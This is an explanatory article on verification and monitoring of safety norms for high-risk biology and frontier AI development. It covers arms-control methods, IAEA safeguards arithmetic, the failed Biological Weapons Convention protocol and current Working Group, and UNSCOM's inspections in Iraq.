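# Verification and monitoring of high-risk biology and frontier AI development

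## What does it mean to verify a safety norm?

Verification is the use of evidence to judge whether a party keeps a rule it has accepted. Governments worked out most of its methods in arms control, where a state that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have given it up too. High-risk biology and frontier AI development now face much the same problem. Biological laboratories handle pathogens that could start an epidemic if they escaped or somebody released them on purpose. A few companies train frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, whose misuse or malfunction could do harm far beyond the companies' customers. Both the laboratories and the companies work under safety norms, which are rules, pledges or treaty duties meant to keep dangerous research or systems from causing harm.

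Some of these norms bind states. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or hold biological weapons. It has no inspectors because negotiations on a protocol that would have created them collapsed in 2001. Other norms bind a single laboratory through its licence, or an AI developer through a law or its own published promise. In every case, the party bound by the norm knows far more about its own conduct than outsiders do, and it often has legitimate reasons, such as patents, patient data or national defence, to keep some of that information private.

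Unless states find a way around this, agreements that everyone would like may never come about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain if both held back but neither dares to do so on trust alone. It calls the party that tries to show its good conduct the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. Under many treaties, each state is both. For example, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

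### From a rule to a judgement

*Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a United Nations panel of government experts, defined verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party complies with its obligations. Monitoring is the continuous collection of that information. For example, a camera over a loading dock monitors the dock, and verification starts when somebody compares the footage with what the operator said would pass through.

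Before anyone can verify a norm, someone has to restate it as a claim that evidence could contradict. "Handle dangerous pathogens responsibly" is too vague to check. A checkable version is "Keep this virus only in rooms at biosafety level 3 or 4, and log every transfer", because finding a vial in an ordinary refrigerator would show that the claim was false. (Levels 3 and 4 are the two strictest grades of containment, and a laboratory built to either is called a high-containment laboratory.) In AI, "develop safely" might become "run no training above 10^26 FLOP without outside approval". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. The United Nations panel recommended that states define their commitments, where circumstances allow, so that others can verify them.

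A precise rule may be only a proxy for safety, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) analyses a cap on training compute (compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation done on them). Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that they chose this proxy because AI safety is still too poorly understood to support a discussion of better rules. A developer could stay under such a cap and still build something harmful, and an inspector who checked only the cap would correctly report that the developer had complied.

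Next, the party makes a declaration, in which it lists its sites, materials or activities. A declaration is useful even if the party may be cheating, because it gives the Verifier a list from which to choose inspections and figures to test. It also makes cheating harder. A party that hides a room must then keep the floor plan, staff list, purchase records and electricity bill consistent with a building that lacks that room.

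The Verifier then compares the declaration with evidence that the declaring party does not control. States can watch one another from outside with satellites and other tools, which arms controllers call national technical means. Other evidence, such as camera footage, seals, samples, interviews and site visits, requires the host's cooperation. The United Nations panel advised layering several of these tools because each has gaps.

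A mismatch between the evidence and the declaration is an anomaly. It may have a mundane cause, such as a typing error, a drifting instrument, or a shipment sent in one year and received in the next. The Verifier usually asks about it first, then requests more records, and may then make another visit. Some treaties also let a state that suspects another of a violation demand an inspection at short notice, called a challenge inspection. The host and the inspectors may agree on managed access, which limits what the inspectors see and uses other evidence in place of whatever the host withholds.

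The last step is to judge compliance. The panel left ultimate responsibility for this with the treaty's member states, not the inspectors. It also distinguished a state that misreads its duties, or lacks the means to carry them out, from one that breaks them on purpose. Advice and training may correct an honest failure, while a deliberate breach may go as far as the Security Council. In both cases, the judgement has to come before the weapon exists or the pathogen escapes, because a later finding defeats the purpose of verification.

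### Declared activity, undeclared sites and intent

Verifying an agreement can mean checking what a party has declared, finding what it left out, or working out what it intends to do with any of it. A system can be good at one of these tasks and nearly useless at the others.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into bombs, distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration (whether what it contains is true) from its completeness (whether it contains everything). The *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists what the agency tries to detect in a state whose agreement covers all nuclear material: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. For decades the agency concentrated on declared facilities. After undeclared material was discovered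 at undeclared locations in some states, it began a programme in 1993 to strengthen its checks on completeness. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency access to more information and places.

Verifying that a state has declared all its nuclear material takes much more evidence than verifying that the declared material is in order. In 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, as the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026) reported from the IAEA's annual statement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, and an EU statement to the agency's board (2026) described the wider evaluation of those states as still under way. This does not imply that the 63 are hiding anything.

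Even the easier task fails if the party stops declaring. According to a 2026 IAEA report, the agency told Iran in January 2026 that without declarations, reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. The agency's warning was not a finding of guilt, although a worried neighbour may treat it as one.

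Inspectors cannot observe intent directly, as they can a site or a quantity of material. When IAEA analysts map the paths by which a state could acquire material for a bomb, they make no judgement about whether it intends to follow one. That works tolerably well for plutonium but less well for dual-use items, meaning knowledge, equipment or systems that serve both peaceful and harmful ends, because the main question about these is their purpose. The United Nations panel conceded that some violations involving dual-use items may go undetected, or may be hard to confirm as illicit even when detected. Inspectors can gather hints about purpose, such as a false declaration or a quantity that no stated use explains. A norm can also avoid the problem by forbidding an act whatever its motive. For example, only two repositories in the world are authorised to keep smallpox virus, so a vial found anywhere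 else is a breach, and inspectors don't need to establish why it was there.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can count

Bomb material is scarce, difficult to make and easy to weigh. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into metal bomb components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use the two figures to determine how much material they must not lose track of and how often they must check it.

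Most of the daily work is bookkeeping supported by instruments. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the stock on hand, and seals and cameras help inspectors confirm that nobody has touched an item since they last measured it. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

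Chemical inspectors have a messier job, since many ingredients of nerve agents have ordinary industrial uses. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any weapons they hold and the plants that handle listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which has about a hundred inspectors according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, then checks equipment, records and samples against the declaration. The scale of a chemical arsenal helps inspectors, because a stockpile fit for a war runs to tonnes that must be made and stored. Modern analysis can also identify minute traces of an agent such as sarin, which has no civilian use, so a confirmed trace leaves little room for dispute.

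### What changes in biology and AI

Because living things multiply, a few cells in a vial can become litres of culture within days. Biology therefore has no threshold quantity like the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards, and an auditor's count of every vial would soon be out of date. The incubators, fermenters and centrifuges that a weapons programme would use are also found in hospitals, universities and breweries. The work needs only a few rooms, which look like any others in satellite images. Many dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, so a trace of one in a sample may come from a local outbreak or from legal research.

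Bookkeeping also fails for AI, but for a different reason. A trained model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal much either. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin with a cluster of graphics processors that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They argue that an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemical inspector could often just check whether a substance is present. They add that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures are still largely valid, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

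Training the largest AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which have no equivalent in biology. Harack and colleagues consider compute easier to control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. Scher and Thiergart expect the largest training runs to happen in a few large data centres if there are no restrictions, but they expect a ban on large runs to push violators towards covert work spread over many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that spreading out a run will reduce efficiency only slightly, so checks have to cover small data centres too. If that is right, the large facilities that make AI look like a nuclear problem exist partly because no rule restricts large runs, and a strict rule could gradually disperse the work to smaller sites.

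### How many sites to visit

The IAEA can visit nearly every site it needs to. By its own count, it made more than 3,000 field verifications in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about two for each. An inspectorate for laboratories or data centres might have more sites to cover and fewer staff, in which case it would have to inspect only a sample of them.

Suppose the list has N sites, of which d break the rule, and inspectors visit n of them at random. Suppose too, for the moment, that a visit always exposes a violation. The probability of finding at least one violator is

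P = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance of an unlucky draw: the number of samples that contain only innocent sites, divided by the number of all possible samples.

If inspectors visit 20 of 100 sites at random, they have a 20% chance of finding a single violator and a 68% chance of finding at least one of five. To raise either chance to 90%, they would need 90 visits if there is one violator and 37 if there are five. Random visits are therefore decent at exposing widespread cheating but poor at exposing a single violator, which is a problem in fields where one site may be enough to cause a disaster.

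Repeated sampling makes inspectors more likely to find a violator. If they visit a fresh random sample of 20 of the 100 sites every year, a lone violator has an 80% chance of escaping each year's sample and a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of escaping all five samples over five years, so inspectors have a 67% chance of finding it. Visiting the sites in rotation would reach all of them in five years, but a site visited in the first year could then violate the norm for the next four without being inspected.

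Inspectors may visit a site and still miss a violation. If they recognise violations only half the time, the yearly chance of finding a lone violator falls from 20% to 10%, and the five-year chance from 67% to 41%. With five violators, the one-year chance falls from 68% to 41%. The IAEA gives the same 50% probability for detecting a gross defect in an example of how thoroughly inspectors might check fresh reactor fuel. The agency also samples within facilities, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's training presentation *IAEA Sampling Plan* explains. No such formula covers undeclared sites, which are laboratories or data centres that should be on the list but are not. They have no chance of a random visit, however many visits the inspectorate can pay for.

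### When the test is wrong

Inspectors can miss violations, but they can also wrongly suspect parties that are complying. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that an advisory group proposed numerical detection goals to the IAEA in 1977, which included a probability of false alarm as well as a probability of detection. The agency accepted the figures as provisional, non-binding guidelines for planning.

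False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sites break a rule, and a screening test based on, say, purchase records or power consumption flags 80% of violators and 5% of compliant sites. It would flag 8 violators and about 500 compliant sites, so only about 1.6% of flagged sites would be violators. Passing the test is also modest evidence of compliance, since it lowers the probability that a site is a violator from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 4,700.

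A flag from such a test is therefore a reason to look again, and an inspectorate that published its flags as accusations would be wrong about 98 times in 100. If it put the 508 flagged sites through a second test of the same quality, about 6 violators and 25 innocent sites would remain, raising the share of violators to 20%. If the second check were instead a site visit with sampling that wrongly implicated only 1 innocent site in 1,000, the share would rise to about 93%. Both figures assume that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. A vaccine plant flagged for buying a lot of growth medium will look suspicious again if inspectors re-read its invoices, so the follow-up has to use a different kind of evidence.

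Each further stage of checking also misses some violators. If two checks each catch 80% of violators, only 64% will be caught by both, and 4 of the original 10 would probably go undetected. Good leads make this trade-off less severe. Among sites where a whistleblower or a satellite image has already raised the probability of a violation to 1 in 20, about 46% of the original screening test's flags would be correct. Without such leads, the inspectorate must plan for some 500 follow-ups to catch 6 or 8 violators, and nearly all of the people it investigates will have done nothing wrong.

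## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspectors?

Suspicious activity calls for a follow-up visit, but the Biological Weapons Convention employs nobody to make one. Its 189 member states share a small secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, and a budget of roughly $2 million a year. The convention has no inspectors partly because of what it bans and partly because a negotiation over verification collapsed in 2001. Diplomats have spent the past four years trying to return to the subject.

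### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins (poisons made by living things), except in types and quantities justified by a peaceful purpose. Arms controllers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a laboratory to keep anthrax bacteria for testing vaccines, but not to keep the same bacteria for developing a weapon.

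A list of banned germs would have been easier to enforce, but it would have gone out of date. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's many reports on the treaty's meetings, points out that the criterion covers even undiscovered pathogens and toxins. The drawback is that a sample rarely shows whether a country has broken the treaty. A stray vial of smallpox is a breach in itself, but an inspector who found a vial of anthrax would still have to ask why it was there.

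Article III forbids members to help anyone else acquire biological weapons, and Article IV requires them to enforce the convention's ban on these weapons at home, on private companies as well as government laboratories. Article X gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful use. Many developing countries regard Article X as what they get in return for joining, and this has complicated every later attempt to add inspections.

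A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty has two formal options. It can ask for consultations under Article V, or it can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The UN Secretary-General can also have experts investigate an alleged attack, but a secret stockpile would not trigger that procedure.

Members also exchange confidence-building measures, yearly reports in which each state describes its relevant laboratories and activities. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that 117 states had filed for 2025 by 9 December, a record for the sixth year in a row. The other 72 members had filed nothing. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that the secretariat's 2025 annual report counted 113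 submissions, 74 of which the submitting states had restricted. The public could therefore read 39, from about one member in five.

A missing report is poor evidence that a state is violating the treaty. Bhutan told delegates in August 2025 that small states mostly lack the staff to compile one, and other delegations agreed. Members also disagree on whether they have to file. Some call the reports voluntary, and others think a political commitment carries some obligation. In the terms used earlier, the reports are declarations of a sort, but even a complete one proves little because the treaty has no Verifier to visit the sites and check it.

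### From VEREX to a draft protocol

Governments first examined verification as a technical question, through a group of government experts known as VEREX. In 1992 and 1993, the group reviewed possible measures and identified 21, some for use on site and some from a distance. Its September 1993 report concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events, nobody has examined the science and technology of verification as thoroughly since, so the diplomats now discussing it rely on a study that predates most of modern biotechnology.

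In 1994 a special conference of the treaty's members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group began work in 1995, and its members submitted more than 450 working papers. By 2001 they had a 343-page draft full of square brackets marking disputed wording. That March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with his own 218-page compromise.

Tóth's draft had three main tools: declarations, visits and investigations. States would declare certain facilities and activities, including biodefence programmes (research on protection against biological attack) and work with listed pathogens. An international organisation would send staff on "transparency visits" to randomly chosen declared sites, and could make other visits to clear up a doubtful declaration. A state that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation, either at a particular facility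 or in the field, for example after an unusual outbreak of disease.

The Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July 2001. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that in the first two days of plenary statements, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text even with changes. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called this a double rejection, because the United States also refused any further effort to negotiate such an agreement. The group made decisions by consensus, so the US refusal was enough to stop the negotiations.

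### Would it have caught anyone?

The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) relies mainly on the number of facilities relevant to the treaty. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. The chemical treaty could require states to declare every plant of certain kinds, because the ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive and need recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant of that kind was suspicious in itself. He argued that almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, so the protocol would cover a nearly random subset of the relevant sites, and inspectors would visit a random subset of those.

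If a hypothetical country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year, a violator at a random site has a 5% chance of being on the list and, if it is, a 10% chance of a visit that year. Its overall chance of a visit is 0.5% a year. The chance of detection is lower still, because a violator could deliberately stay off the list and a visit could find nothing. Mahley added that most visits would go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which he considered the least likely to cheat.

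The protocol's defenders could accept this arithmetic and still support the protocol. Pearson and colleagues described it as part of a "web of deterrence", along with controls on pathogens, defences against an attack, and a firm international response to any use. They wrote that no single measure would be enough, but that together the measures could persuade a government that a weapons programme would be detected and punished. Routine visits also give states a reason to keep their declarations accurate.

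Mahley was right that random visits would seldom expose a hidden weapons laboratory, but he should not have treated this first objection as decisive, because the draft also provided for investigations that start from a suspicion. His answer on investigations was that American officials had considered the most intrusive on-site measures physically possible and concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. Most of the evidence on what inspectors can learn inside a biological site comes from Iraq and from the trial inspections of the 1990s.

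### Trade secrets and biodefence

Mahley's second objection was that visits would harm innocent companies. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment may make it cheaper to run than a competitor's. The draft let a host withhold such information, but Mahley thought that firms would have to use this right constantly, that inspectors might infer the secrets anyway, and that a firm that kept withholding information would look guilty. A rival or a hostile government could then accuse the firm, which could refute the charge only by revealing the secret.

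The complaint that inspectors would learn too little about weapons is compatible with the complaint that they would learn too much about business. A visitor can see how large a fermenter is without being able to tell whether it has a hostile purpose.

Pearson and colleagues replied that several American fears had no basis in the text. They also reviewed the working papers the United States had submitted over the years. One, from September 1998, proposed language on access and on guarding against abuse during investigations, and two others described how clarification visits might work. The United States evidently thought then that such rules could be drafted. It is less clear whether they would have protected a vaccine maker in practice, because neither side estimated the likely losses. Inspectors were already entering commercial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests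 that an industry can tolerate the risk, although Mahley maintained that commercially sensitive information in biology was more varied and harder to protect.

His third objection concerned biodefence. The United States had the largest declared programme of any participant and therefore, he said, the most to lose. A full account of the programme would show an enemy what American defences could and could not stop. If the protocol exempted sensitive work from declaration, a cheat could use the same exemptions. Mahley saw no level of disclosure that would protect American defences and still help to catch cheats.

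However, the United States had itself proposed detailed wording for declarations of biodefence activities in October 1998, and more in June 1999. Pearson and colleagues argued that such papers gave no sign that the government had been constantly unhappy with the whole approach since 1995, as Mahley claimed. The inference is weak, since a delegation may try to improve a clause that it would rather not have. But the papers are evidence against the idea that no declaration of biodefence work could ever be tolerable. Every state with a biodefence programme faces the dilemma, yet most of those at the negotiations were prepared to accept Tóth's compromise.

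Some Americans were also prepared to accept the draft protocol. James Leonard, a former US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, argued at a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection that completing the protocol would enhance American security despite its clear imperfections (*Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2001). He was comparing the draft with having no protocol, while Mahley compared it with what an effective regime would have to achieve. Mahley promised that the United States would explore other approaches within months, but none of them gave the treaty an inspectorate.

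The United States was probably not the only obstacle to a working inspectorate. In the same week, according to Mahley, one delegation wanted every reference to confidential business information deleted, and there was also a demand that members dissolve their separate export-control arrangements once the protocol took effect. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, heard diplomats suggest that some colleagues had endorsed the text to "score cheap points" before an American refusal that everyone expected. Some of the 50-odd endorsements might not have survived a real vote, but the rejection meant they were never tested.

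### The Working Group

Verification stayed off the treaty's agenda for 21 years. Members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty, and in 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to strengthen it. Compliance and verification was one of the group's seven topics. Its members soon found that they agreed on the need for some kind of verification but on little else, so their work on this topic has mainly been to design another group. They have not tried to write a new protocol.

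This would be an "open-ended" working group, which in UN usage means any member state may take part. It would examine concrete measures to build confidence in compliance and to detect and deter violations, along with their legal, technical and financial aspects. The secretariat estimated that 20 days of meetings a year would cost about $600,000, or about 30% of the treaty's current annual budget. The Tenth Review Conference in 2027 would have to create the group, which would report its results to the Eleventh in 2032. Serious negotiation of an inspection system could follow. CBW Events estimates that even if talks on a legal instrument began at once, a new organisation would be a decade or more away.

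Delegates have still fought hard over the mandate. The chairman's draft used the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which the 2022 conference had chosen because it committed nobody. Some delegations object to the word "possible" because they believe no effective verification system has ever been voluntary. Others accept that a system needs a binding core but would like to explore voluntary additions. In August 2026 the United States raised questions about including "legally-binding" in the text at all.

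States also disagree about what verification should cover. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group look only at Article I and Article II, which requires states to get rid of any weapons they hold. Several countries want to include Article X, so that verification would cover whether rich states share technology as they promised. Others, with no interest in Article X, noted that the American proposal would leave out other prohibitions, such as the one on helping someone else build a weapon. In August the Dutch facilitator found a compromise by borrowing wording from Article I, and delegates have now agreed on nearly all of that passage.

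Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections to the package as a whole. CBW Events describes Iran's objections as substantive and Russia's as largely procedural. Iran wants all parts of the group's mandate to receive equal treatment, and in December 2025 it kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier rounds. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan for a special conference that would have adopted two less contentious parts of the package early, one on scientific advice and one on international assistance. Russia's complaints about the role of observers also reduced the annual meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 to formalities. Guthrie saw Russia speak more often than any other delegation, but could not tell whether its diplomats were trying to improve the text or trying to delay.

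Any one of these states can hold up the result because the Working Group, like the Ad Hoc Group before it, decides by consensus. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has tried to stop states from using this rule to veto minor changes in wording. At one session he refused any amendment that only a single delegation supported. This helps the group agree on individual paragraphs, but one state can still block the final adoption.

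Delegates have agreed on most of the text, but that is a poor guide to their odds of success. They had formally agreed on about half of it in December 2025. By the end of the February session they had agreed on 75%, formally or informally, and after the August session the secretariat put the figure at 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). However, all the agreements are provisional until members adopt the whole document. When Meyer asked the August session to confirm passages already accepted in informal talks, somebody objected to the first one. To let work continue on other subjects, he had also set aside three of the hardest: economic sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting, and the role of consensus.

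UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last five working days in the group's mandate. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic but that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. A few delegates have begun to raise the idea of moving the work to a different forum. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but has no counterpart to Article X to argue over.

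### An AI verification system

Meanwhile, the United States, which had ended the last attempt, appeared to change its position. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

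A few days before the Working Group met that December, the US mission in Geneva briefed several member states on the idea, and officials from Washington presented it to a wider audience on 15 December. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for an American lunchtime event in Geneva, lists verification among the things AI could help with. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave the main speech. He suggested that AI could help states compile their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and trace their source, and improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Verification came up again in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI.

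Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, was in the audience. In *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), he complains that the United States submitted no working paper and never explained what kind of verification it had in mind. Most of the uses on DiNanno's list concern how states carry out the treaty at home. When a campaigner asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, or maintain confidence in it, the speakers avoided the questions.

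Other critics have focused on the word "trust". CBW Events asks whether governments would give a shared system classified information that might leak, and whether they would accept a finding whose reasons nobody could trace. The Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that a system trained only on public reports would miss the 74 that states restricted, and would mostly flag the states that had been open. The article favours a one-year voluntary trial in which software produces leads for human analysts and a state can reply in writing before anyone pursues a lead. It also notes that software cannot create inspection powers that the members have not agreed to. Faster analysis of the existing reports does not provide the consent to outside checks that has been missing since 2001.

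Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reads the speech more hopefully, as a political signal. He agrees that AI cannot fill the gap by itself, but thinks diplomats should use the president's interest while it lasts, for example by inviting the United States to supply poorer members with AI tools for their reports. He found some further encouragement in Russia's description of the proposal as "brilliant", but warned before the December event that the opening was already closing.

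American interest has lasted but has drifted away from verification. When the Working Group met in August 2026, Iran had submitted the only working paper by the opening day, on attacks against medical and biological facilities. On 19 August the United States and Germany held a joint event, which UNODA lists as "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools". The programme covered practical applications for the near term. The organisers said more ambitious ones would have to wait until AI models had matured and the data needed for useful analysis were easier to obtain.

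## What have inspections of biological sites found and missed?

By the time Donald Mahley dismissed intrusive inspections in 2001, inspectors had visited sites in Iraq and the Soviet Union (later Russia), both of which were hiding large biological weapons programmes. The inspectors learned a great deal in both countries, but they could seldom tell from touring a building what its owners had used it for, and much of their best evidence came from suppliers and defectors.

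### Iraq's denials

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq had to declare all of these weapons, UNSCOM would verify the declaration, and the weapons would then be destroyed under international supervision. UNSCOM could choose which sites to inspect and arrive without notice. By October 1995, its helicopters had flown more than 600 missions over Iraq, and its U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had flown 269.

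The first biological team, led by the British microbiologist David Kelly, arrived in August 1991 and went to Salman Pak, a research site near Baghdad, where Iraq admitted to research but not to production. In September another team visited Al Hakam, a desert plant that Iraq described as an animal-feed factory. According to UNSCOM's six-monthly report of October 1995, published in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq maintained in formal declarations in May 1992 and March 1995 that its whole programme had been ten people doing defensive research between 1985 and 1990.

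Iraq said that Al Hakam made animal feed, but the site was unusual for that purpose. Iraq had built it between March and December 1988 at a remote spot about 60 kilometres from Baghdad, according to a later UN history (United Nations, 2005). The buildings stood far apart, and some copied the architecture of Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. These features did not prove that Al Hakam was a weapons site, because a government may have innocent reasons to build a factory in the desert.

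An inspection team can visit a former weapons plant and fail to recognise it, as happened in Iraq in 1994. CBW Events describes an internal report from that inspection, which found that Al Hakam could not be used to produce biological weapons. The report also cleared three vaccine plants, including the foot-and-mouth disease plant at Daura. Some members of the team were furious. By Iraq's later account, Al Hakam had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin in 1990. The Daura plant had made about 5,400 litres of concentrated toxin in its vaccine fermenters between November 1990 and mid-January 1991. The report did recommend further monitoring of the sites, so the error did not end the investigation.

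Inspectors also received tips that they could not confirm. A review by UNSCOM's successor, United Nations (2003), mentions reports of suspected facilities, some possibly underground, but searches found nothing that matched the descriptions.

### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM went back over everything it knew and tried to draw up a material balance, as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium. It did this for equipment and for growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories raise bacteria. For any period, the sum should come out as

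acquired = used + lost or destroyed + still in stock

Inspectors could more easily check how much growth medium Iraq had acquired than what it had done with it. Iraq had bought the medium abroad, and former suppliers were willing to share what they knew, but Iraq controlled most of the evidence about what happened to the medium afterwards.

UNSCOM established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, but inspectors could trace only about 22 tonnes. A UK Parliament briefing lists the missing 17 tonnes among UNSCOM's concerns. Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospitals, which use it to diagnose infections. But Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted them almost two centuries. Iraq supported its claim with forged documents, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*.

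The gap showed that Iraq's declaration was false, because neither hospitals nor ten researchers could have needed that much growth medium. The gap could not show what Iraq had grown, how much, or whether any of it had gone into a weapon. Some of the missing medium might have spoiled or still been in a warehouse. UNSCOM needed other evidence to answer those questions, but it now had a specific discrepancy that Iraq had to explain. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, notes that the 1994 review also strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant.

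In March 1995 at least two members of the Security Council were pressing for an end to trade sanctions, but the evidence on growth medium convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major biological programme. Iraq wanted the sanctions lifted and knew that the unresolved biological issue was an obstacle. On 1 July it admitted that it had run an offensive programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It still denied having put them into weapons, and repeated the denial in a written declaration on 4 August.

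### The general who left

Three days later, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan. He had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods. Iraq's government at once blamed him for hiding information from the UN and invited UNSCOM's chairman back to Baghdad. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted less than two weeks earlier and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents.

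Iraq admitted to production five weeks before Kamel left, under pressure from the supplier evidence. It admitted to the weapons after he left but before UNSCOM's chairman had spoken to him, since the two men met only on the chairman's way home. Accounts of the episode often credit Kamel with exposing the programme, but these dates suggest that his role was less direct. His departure seems to have mattered mainly because Iraq could no longer control what UNSCOM would hear. Iraq disclosed the weapons itself and tried to blame him.

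Iraq now described a programme far larger than a ten-person research project. It said it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer, and had put more than half of the total into munitions. UNSCOM warned that it could not yet vouch for Iraq's figures.

UNSCOM also monitored biological work across Iraq so that a weapons programme could not restart unnoticed. The system, in full operation from April 1995, covered 79 sites. Five had played a significant part in the weapons programme. Most of the others were ordinary workplaces, including 35 research and university sites, 8 diagnostic laboratories, and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. A team based in Baghdad made more than 150 visits in about six months, most of them without notice, and 22 cameras monitored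 equipment at three of the sites. Nine sites received the most intense monitoring.

Such a system can detect when a dairy's fermenter moves or starts running at night, but it is much less able to reveal what the fermenter did five years earlier. Inspectors visited Al Hakam more than 20 times in those six months, with cameras running inside, but Iraq itself revealed the extent of the plant's past work. UNSCOM had the plant demolished in 1996. All of UNSCOM's work, including on chemical weapons and missiles, cost about $20 million a year in operating expenses, not counting the many staff and aircraft that governments supplied. That is about ten times the current annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, for inspections in one country.

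### Why the account never closed

After Iraq admitted to making weapons, UNSCOM had to use the material balance to determine whether Iraq had declared its whole programme and whether anything was left. This was harder than establishing that a programme had existed.

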